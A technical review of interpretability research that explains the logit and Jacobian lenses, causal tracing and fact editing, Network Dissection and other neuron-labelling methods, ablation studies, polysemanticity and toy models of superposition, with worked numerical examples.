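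There is decent evidence that surface properties come early, and much weaker evidence that grammar precedes meaning. Two studies that did not rely on the usual labelled probes are consistent with this. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) grouped BERT's activations without preset labels and found mostly shallow, word-based groups in lower layers and more semantic ones in higher layers. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) recovered the layer ordering from BERT's predictions of missing words, but the layers differed between categories of words.

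### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model offers a way to inspect its middle layers without training a probe. At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same thing to the stream r at an earlier layer:

lens(r) = softmax(W_U · norm(r))

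Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Each layer adds to the stream, so an answer can build up gradually. One example, which ignores the rescaling, is a four-layer model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of".

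| Layer | Adds to "Seattle" | Total | Adds to "Portland" | Total | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Portland |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Portland |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.8 | Seattle |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Seattle |

The lens first shows "Seattle" at layer 3, but that layer supplied less than a third of Seattle's final score. Seattle would still be ahead if any one layer's contribution were removed. The layer where the answer appears is the point where one running total overtakes another, which need not be the layer that contributes most to the answer's score.

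The depth at which a concept appears also depends on the method used to detect it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on which culture a mythological motif belongs to. In every model, the logit lens began ranking the correct answer first only in the last 12% of layers. Linear probes could detect the culture at least as early, and often much earlier, even in models whose answers defaulted to Greece and Rome.

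One reason for the gap is that the logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words along the same directions as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduce a correction called the Jacobian lens. They nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, calculate how the final layer would change at the current and later positions, and average this effect over 1,000 texts. The result is one matrix per layer, J_ℓ, and the lens becomes

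lens(r) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ r))

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, showed abstract words in a middle band, and switched to the next token in the last few layers. While the model counted to five after a request to "introspect deeply", the readouts included words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness", none of which it was about to write. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this kind of content, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, so the middle-layer words reflect content that the model uses.

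The noise in the early layers is weaker evidence, because the lens can show only concepts that have a single-token name and tend to affect what the model will say. Early layers could well contain concepts that fail either condition.

### Middle and late layers

In current models, different concepts are easiest to read at different depths. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) probed every layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and found that truthfulness was most readable in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment were most readable in later ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the identity of the input token is easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Its readability then partly recovers before declining again near the end.

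Some concepts can be detected about equally well at every depth. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as physics, countries and parts of the body, in four language models, and the average detection score varied little from layer to layer. The concept of a country is probably already present when a model first represents a word such as "France". When the same study searched those layers for concepts without using labels, the number it found followed a U-shaped curve, with the low point at 22–33% of the depth.

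If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, they may not contain a good general summary of a text. Skean and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) by using the activations of each layer as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In several kinds of model, middle layers often did better than the last one, so anyone who probes only the final layer could easily underestimate what a model encodes.

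In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured how much each layer changes the computation. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models they studied, layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first. Skipping a later layer also had a much smaller effect on the computation for subsequent tokens than skipping an earlier one. They found no evidence that models used more depth on problems that require more steps. The later layers seemed mainly to refine the current prediction, which fits the switch to the next token that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

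### Facts in the weights

None of this locates the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, since the model has to have it even while it is processing a recipe. The leading account puts such facts in the MLPs. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues start from the formula for an MLP's output, without the constants:

m(x) = Σ f(k_i · x) v_i

The sum runs over the neurons. The vector k_i, called the key, contains the weights coming into neuron i, and f is the nonlinear function. If the input x matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its outgoing weights v_i, called the value, to the residual stream. A neuron would then store a rule of the form "if the text looks like this, promote these next words".

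Geva and colleagues collected the texts that most strongly activated a sample of neurons in a 16-layer language model. Readers found repeated patterns in these texts. In lower layers the patterns tended to be shallow, such as texts ending in the same word, while in upper layers they more often concerned a topic, such as television programmes. The neurons' values, read through the unembedding matrix, began to match the words that followed those texts only in the upper layers.

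But looking up a fact usually takes more than one neuron. In at least 68% of cases, the top prediction of a whole MLP differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. The key-value formula describes each neuron's contribution exactly, but the MLP's output is the sum of many contributions.

#### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), tried to find where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

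- In the first run, the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle normally.
- In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
- In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation vector from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, restoring the vector at the last token of the subject had its largest effect around layer 15 of 48. MLPs mattered much more than attention at this position. The location is approximate, because the MLPs' effect was measured by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time.

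They then edited a fact by changing the second weight matrix W of one MLP. Let k be the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and v the output that would make the model give the new answer. A simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For an activation pattern perpendicular to k, the output does not change. The real method also takes into account which patterns are common, to disturb them less. The edit changes the outgoing weights of every neuron that is active in k, so even a successful edit to one layer is no evidence that one neuron stores the fact.

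These edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect. But in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero. Edit success did depend on the layer, but once the researchers knew which layer they had edited, the tracing result for that fact barely improved their predictions of whether the edit would succeed.

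In the four-layer example, Seattle ends one point ahead of Portland, so adding slightly more than one point to Portland at any layer changes the answer. An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. In a real model, later layers also react to the change, but a successful edit is still poor evidence of where the original fact was stored.

### Whether a layer is a natural unit

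Once a layer has written a feature into the residual stream, the feature remains there unless a later layer removes it. A probe may therefore find it equally well at layer 5 and at layer 20, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. A depth curve measures what is in the stream at each point, but gives little information about which layer put it there. For much the same reason, researchers editing the board in Othello-GPT had to repeat the edit at several layers.

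Image networks without a residual stream don't have cleanly separate layers either. Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting a network in the middle lowered its performance even when the task stayed the same. Zeiler and Fergus retrained their network with some of its layers removed. Its error on ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 45.4% without layers 3 and 4, to 44.8% without layers 6 and 7, and to 71.3% without all four. The network evidently needed a certain amount of depth but could work without either pair of layers.

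A layer can also have almost no role. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network learned its task, but their probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped layers.

A layer's relative depth is probably more meaningful than its number. Tenney and colleagues found that each task peaked at about the same fraction of the way up in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from a shallower model's residual stream to a deeper model's, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers.

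Each neuron belongs to one layer, because its activation exists only inside that layer's MLP. But its effect goes into the shared stream, where neurons in distant layers can add to the same direction. Searching for neuron groups one layer at a time would split such a set into partial groups or miss it altogether.

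## When a single neuron counts as a concept detector

A researcher can easily label a single neuron by finding the few inputs in a large collection that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. Whether the neuron detects that concept also depends on how it responds to all the other inputs and how its activation affects the rest of the network.

### Three tests of a label

The weakest test is whether the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly share the concept. This test ignores nearly all of the data. The top twenty images out of a million can all show beds while the neuron also responds, a little less strongly, to thousands of images of car parks.

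A stronger test sets a threshold above which the neuron counts as active, then counts errors over all inputs. Precision is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron is active. Precision also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of images with a bed, which is its recall, and on 10% of images without one. If half of all images show a bed, its precision is 90%. If only 1% do, its precision is about 8%, because most of the images that activate it come from the much larger group without beds.

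The strongest test is an intervention, such as removing the neuron. If the label "bed" is right, removing the neuron should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms but not beaches. A neuron can pass the other tests and fail this one. For example, the neuron h3, added to the two-neuron network earlier, detected the input x3 perfectly but had no effect on the output.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that produces a single number from the input, including a direction, so these tests apply to weighted groups of neurons as well as single neurons.

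### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison between neurons and concepts for image networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect images with labelled pixels. Their collection, Broden, merges several older ones and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".
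2. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of each image and mark every pixel above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels of each concept.
5. Give the neuron the best-matching concept as its label, provided the match score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

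IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

Both counts run over the whole collection. If a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, trees cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both, the IoU is 300/2,700, or 0.11. The precision is then 30% and the recall 15%. In general,

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore quite lenient. A neuron with equal precision and recall passes if both are just under 8%. But the fixed 0.5% threshold makes it harder for neurons to pass for common concepts. If a concept covers more than about 12.5% of all pixels, even a mask that lies entirely inside it scores below 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their counts are better for comparing networks than for estimating how many neurons are good detectors.

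A low IoU can also understate how well a neuron detects a concept, because outlining an object is harder than noticing it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found an "airplane" neuron with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else). The network had learned to classify scenes such as airfields, from labels that didn't include airplanes.

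#### Counts by layer

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports counts for AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, trained here on scenes. The counts rely on descriptions that human raters wrote for each neuron from the image patches that activated it most. Other raters judged whether each description was valid, and if it was, raters also judged the neuron's automatic label.

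| Layer | Neurons with a valid description | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The remaining neurons in the second column responded to materials. The shift from colours and textures to objects fits the progression Zeiler and Fergus described. But the raters saw only the patches that activated each neuron most strongly, so the 76% of layer 5 neurons with a valid description had passed only the weakest test.

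Automatic counts show a similar trend near the top of VGG-16, a deeper network. In the 2020 study, the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, neurons matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several neurons often matched the same one.

The matches between neurons and concepts depend on the task the network was trained for. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors. The matches also depend on measuring single neurons, since random mixtures of the same neurons matched far fewer concepts.

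The method can only choose labels from Broden. It gave the label "chequered" to one AlexNet neuron that people described as a window detector, and "crosswalk" to another that people described as "horizontal lines".

### Labels that combine concepts

Sometimes a neuron follows a rule that no single label captures. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but allowed labels to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so their search scores the single concepts, keeps the best ten, extends each with one more concept, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

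In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the method's single-concept label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to most sports grounds.

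The average IoU across the whole layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise is unsurprising, because the search over up to ten concepts includes every single-concept explanation. An IoU of 0.099 is still low, equivalent to a precision and recall of about 18% each, and Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained.

The formulas are more useful for telling coherent neurons from mixed ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons at random and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. However, the formula alone is not enough to tell the two kinds apart. The images for "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" suggest a detector for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, though the concepts in the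 formula seem unrelated. Other readers could easily classify some of the neurons differently.

A clear label also doesn't make a neuron useful. The scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained neurons (r = 0.31), but Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another (r = −0.60). Many of the language network's neurons were easy to describe because they detected crude clues that the network used as shortcuts, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second.

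Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict errors. They added words or image patches that should activate particular neurons, and the networks' answers changed in predictable ways. This partly tests whether those neurons affect the answers, though the added words and patches also affect other neurons.

### Descriptions written and tested by a language model

Broden has no real equivalent for text, where a neuron might respond to almost anything. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to label the neurons of another:

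- Explain: GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
- Simulate: GPT-4 receives the description and other passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
- Score: the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, mainly by their correlation.

A score of 1 would mean the description predicts every rise and fall of the activation. A score of 0.7 means it accounts for about half of the activation's variance, because 0.7² = 0.49.

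Bills and colleagues applied this method to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The average score was about 0.15 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7 on this mixture, and only 732 (0.2%) did on random passages alone. The gap suggests that many descriptions fit a neuron's strongest inputs much better than its typical ones.

A neuron may score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 missed the right description, or because GPT-4 simulated a good one badly. Cammarata's complaint about bad tools applies here, so the 1.7% is best treated as the yield of one method in 2023 rather than as the share of neurons that are readable.

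High scores can also mislead. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked these descriptions for false alarms, misses and causal effects. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Neurons with strong evidence

#### Sentiment

One of the clearest examples is a unit in a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that processes text one step at a time. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained such a network, with 4,096 hidden units, only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units.

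Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, and the resulting reviews were positive or negative accordingly. The unit therefore passes all three tests, at least on reviews. But sentiment is unusually useful to track for a network trained only on reviews, so this case is weak evidence about how common such neurons are elsewhere.

#### Pictures and words

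CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In 2021 Goh and colleagues found a neuron in its final layer that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They compared such neurons with cells that neuroscientists had reported in human brains, including one that responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name.

Feucht and Bau include a sceptical comment on this comparison. CLIP has to connect images with high-level meanings to succeed at its training task, so we should expect responses to both pictures and words. It is more surprising that a single neuron accounts for so much of the response. The brain result is also contentious, and one of the researchers who first reported it has since come to doubt that line of work.

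Goh and colleagues also tested a "finance" neuron by pasting dollar signs onto a photograph of a poodle. CLIP then classified the photograph as a piggy bank. The result fits the neuron's label, but the dollar signs also changed the activations of other neurons.

#### Single-neuron probes

Instead of starting with a neuron and looking for its concept, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with a concept and looked for its neuron. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that may read at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe has to find the one neuron that best separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. They searched for more than 100 concepts in seven language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and scored each probe on new inputs by

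F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.95 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.90, so the best of these neurons fit their test data far more closely than Network Dissection requires.

One neuron was active on French text, and another on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go programs but not in other programming languages. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting the kind of text that activated the neuron, but hardly affected its predictions of other text.

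However, the damage varied widely between models. Removing a single neuron from the smallest model raised its average error measure on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can evidently be a good detector without being very important, perhaps because other neurons carry much of the same information.

Precision and recall also helped correct labels. The label "passive verb" was too narrow for one neuron, which was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another neuron was active on most verbs but not on passive ones, so "verb" was too broad. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, though both follow fairly regular patterns.

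A neuron can have a high F1 and still be labeled wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. In a wider sample of text, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. The test data didn't show this because its negative examples were random tokens, few of which were headings. Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim to have proved that the French neuron responds only to French. It was active on French names in other languages, and a sufficiently rare second meaning would not show up in a random sample.

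### Error margins for neuron labels

A research group at Kansas State University has tried to state how reliable each label is. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), the group trained an image network on ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, a program compares the objects in images that activate it with the objects in images that do not. It then searches about two million categories from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first set and excludes the second. The fit is called coverage:

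coverage = (activating images that fit + non-activating images that do not fit) / all images in the two sets

The group tests each label on new pictures, found by searching Google Images for the label, and confirms the label if at least 80% of those pictures activate the neuron. In *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated this with a second network and a second collection of images, and confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 neurons.

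The new pictures were necessary because a label can have high coverage without describing what activates the neuron. Neuron 34 had the label "little bear, cabinet dresser" with a coverage of 0.96, but none of the new pictures of these things activated it. This can happen when most of the images are non-activating. With 10 activating and 240 non-activating images, a label that fits none of the 250 has a coverage of 240/250, which is also 0.96.

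Many of the confirmed neurons had poor precision. A "fence" neuron was active on 99% of fence pictures but also on 78% of other pictures, and the best of the 32, a "crosswalk" neuron, was still active on 23% of other pictures. Six of the confirmed neurons had the label "snowy mountain", which was nearly the name of one of the network's ten output classes. This layer is close to the output, so some of its neurons may simply track the output class.

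#### What the margin measures

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, define a label's error margin as the share of pictures without the concept that still activate the neuron. The margin depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. For a "buffet" neuron, it was 32.7% when any positive activation counted, 12.4% when only activations above a fifth of the neuron's maximum counted, and 0.8% when the threshold was three fifths.

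The 12.4% is the chance that the neuron fires on a picture without a buffet. They misinterpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them. It also fires on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so about 92% of its detections are wrong. The later chapter defines the margin as the difference between how often the neuron fires on pictures with and without the concept, which doesn't give the chance of a wrong detection either.

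The margins also transferred only partly to the scene collection ADE20K. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate for buildings fell from 12.3% to 5.2%, but for buffets it rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. The rate was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 comparisons.

Several neurons often had the same label, so Dalal and colleagues also required them to be active together. One "skyscraper" neuron was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. A set of four neurons was active together on 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of others. Requiring more neurons can only lower both rates, but raising the threshold on one neuron can lower them too, so these numbers don't yet show that the set is the better detector.

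*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal et al., 2026) adds a tool that lets users test their own images. It also reports that large language models can explain neurons about as well as the group's method, with some trade-offs.

### Labels that fail on other data

The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron can resemble each other mainly because they come from the same dataset. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described this as an "interpretability illusion". For individual neurons in BERT, they found the sentences in each of several datasets that produced the strongest activation. The top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but those from another could share a different one. Arbitrary directions in BERT's activation space produced the same effect. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its most extreme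 examples tend to look alike.

Their units were coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, where the architecture gives less reason to expect clear meanings than in the neurons inside its MLPs. But the problem also affects MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found an MLP neuron in a small model that responded to many unrelated pairs of words, including "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations came from the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples could have labelled the neuron a detector for *Schönheit*, the German word for beauty.

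A label therefore needs testing on more than one collection, and on moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

### Whether selective neurons matter

Another objection is that neurons with clear labels may not be doing much of the work. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. They measured each neuron's class selectivity, which for one class is

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

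Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation on that class and m₂ is its average on all the others. Averages of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that is active only for one class has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell. They warned that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also concluded that interpretable neurons are not critical to how well a network generalises.

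In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and in another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Increasing selectivity made networks perform worse. A network can evidently do without strongly class-selective neurons, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

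#### Damage to a single class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50%.

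Damage of this kind barely changes overall accuracy. If a network loses 50 percentage points on one class out of 365 and nothing on the others, its overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity predicted the overall drop poorly, but found that it predicted the largest drop in any one class well. Chance somewhat inflates the largest of 365 drops, but it would not explain why the damaged classes matched the neuron's label so well.

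Bau and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in VGG-16. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing all four cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked up their labels afterwards. This is slightly weaker evidence than predicting the reduction from the labels, but the match between the labels and ski resorts is hard to dismiss.

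These results also show why class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a neuron detects a clear concept. A snow neuron can help classify ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it may respond to one concept and still have low class selectivity. In the same study, the neurons that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes. Training away class selectivity, as Leavitt and Morcos did, could therefore leave many concept detectors in place.

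Most classes nevertheless depended on several neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, class accuracy fell by about 28% after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random neurons had almost no effect.

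## Why one neuron can carry several concepts, and one concept many neurons

The general argument against explaining networks one neuron at a time is that neurons respond to unrelated things, concepts spread over many neurons, and nothing forces a network's features to line up with its neurons. The third point matters most because if features usually lined up with neurons, the first two would be exceptions that researchers could deal with case by case.

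### Mixed neurons and scattered concepts

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found early examples in an image network by generating pictures that strongly activated a chosen neuron. For one neuron, different starting points often led to the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. For other neurons, the pictures showed something coherent, such as an arch. Neurons like the dog-and-bathtub one are probably not rare, since Mu and Andreas later judged that 31% of the neurons they inspected responded to at least some unrelated things.

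But "unrelated" has a clear meaning only in artificial data. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the input features are independent random variables, a neuron that combines them is certainly polysemantic. Features in natural data may not be independent. A neuron that is active on both river banks and savings banks may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work did not check whether the inputs behind a neuron's apparent concepts shared a word form.

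Some measures also classify neurons as polysemantic on weak evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. For positive and negative film reviews, the two sets of neurons overlapped by more than 60%. Random sets of this size would share about 30% of their members, so chance does not explain the overlap. But a neuron that responds to film vocabulary would be in both sets, and so would one that is active on nearly all text. Polysemantic neurons clearly exist, but figures like this one are little help in estimating how common they are.

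The premise that concepts spread over many neurons is easier to support. Recognising ski resorts took several neurons in VGG-16, and removing the French neuron from a large language model did little damage. But this doesn't necessarily rule out explaining neurons one at a time. Six neurons in one of Dalal and colleagues' networks had the label "snowy mountain". If each responded only to snowy mountains, each would have one meaning even though six neurons shared the concept. Sharing is a problem for single-neuron explanations only when the neurons that share a concept also help represent others.

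### Random directions and rotated layers

If features line up with neurons, a neuron should be easier to interpret than a random mixture of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two. For neuron i, they looked at the images with the highest values of

φ(x)·e_i

Here φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, and e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They then replaced e_i with a random vector v and looked at the top images again. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, using images that the networks had not been trained on.

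Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for a neuron had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, but the top images for a random direction had just as much in common. They concluded that most of the meaning was in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual neurons. On this view, a neuron's label would be no more significant than any other direction's.

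Four years later, Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection. They multiplied the activation vector of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old neurons. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one coordinate fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

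The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer can undo Q by multiplying by its transpose. Zhou and colleagues also checked that training still works with a rotated layer. When they retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images and judged them by eye. Suppose one neuron detects beds, with activations up to 10, and another detects buses, with activations up to 8. A direction that weights both by 0.71 scores up to 7.1 on beds and 5.7 on buses, so its top images could easily all show beds. Zhou and colleagues found a real case in a random mixture of neurons. Judged by its top images, it seemed to be a very consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower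 than a single neuron's.

The experiment by Szegedy and colleagues is therefore better evidence against judging neurons by the images that activate them most than against using neurons as units of analysis. The rotation test is also limited, because neurons can easily outperform random mixtures and still be much worse than the best mixtures.

How well neurons match concepts also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the activations of each layer during training. Accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but far fewer concepts matched a neuron. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes while it learns.

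### Why the nonlinearity favours neurons

The rotation test does not explain why the neurons did better. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attribute it to the privileged basis that the nonlinear function creates, which favors features that line up with neurons.

An example with two features, f1 and f2, each either 0 or 1, shows the incentive. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU changes nothing, because no value is negative. Rotating the code by 45 degrees before the ReLU instead gives one neuron 0.71(f1 − f2) and the other 0.71(f1 + f2).

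| f1, f2 | Neurons receive | After ReLU | After turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |

When only f2 is on, ReLU sets the negative number to zero, and rotating the result back assigns half of f2's value to each feature. No weighted sum of the two neurons then gives the exact value of either feature. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their rotation after the nonlinearity.

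But the damage is limited, since a later neuron with a suitable threshold could still detect whether f1 or f2 was on. Elhage and colleagues stress that an incentive for features to line up with neurons doesn't guarantee that they will. They propose that superposition works against this alignment.

### Superposition

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to each other, so some of the features' directions must overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition with two further conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and the features must be usable, meaning that a single decoding procedure can recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

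#### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a small model to find out whether training ever produces superposition. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the average of

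Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. When only feature i is on, with value 1, the output for feature j is ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j). It should be 1 if j is i and 0 otherwise, so any positive overlap between two directions can produce a false signal. This false signal is called interference.

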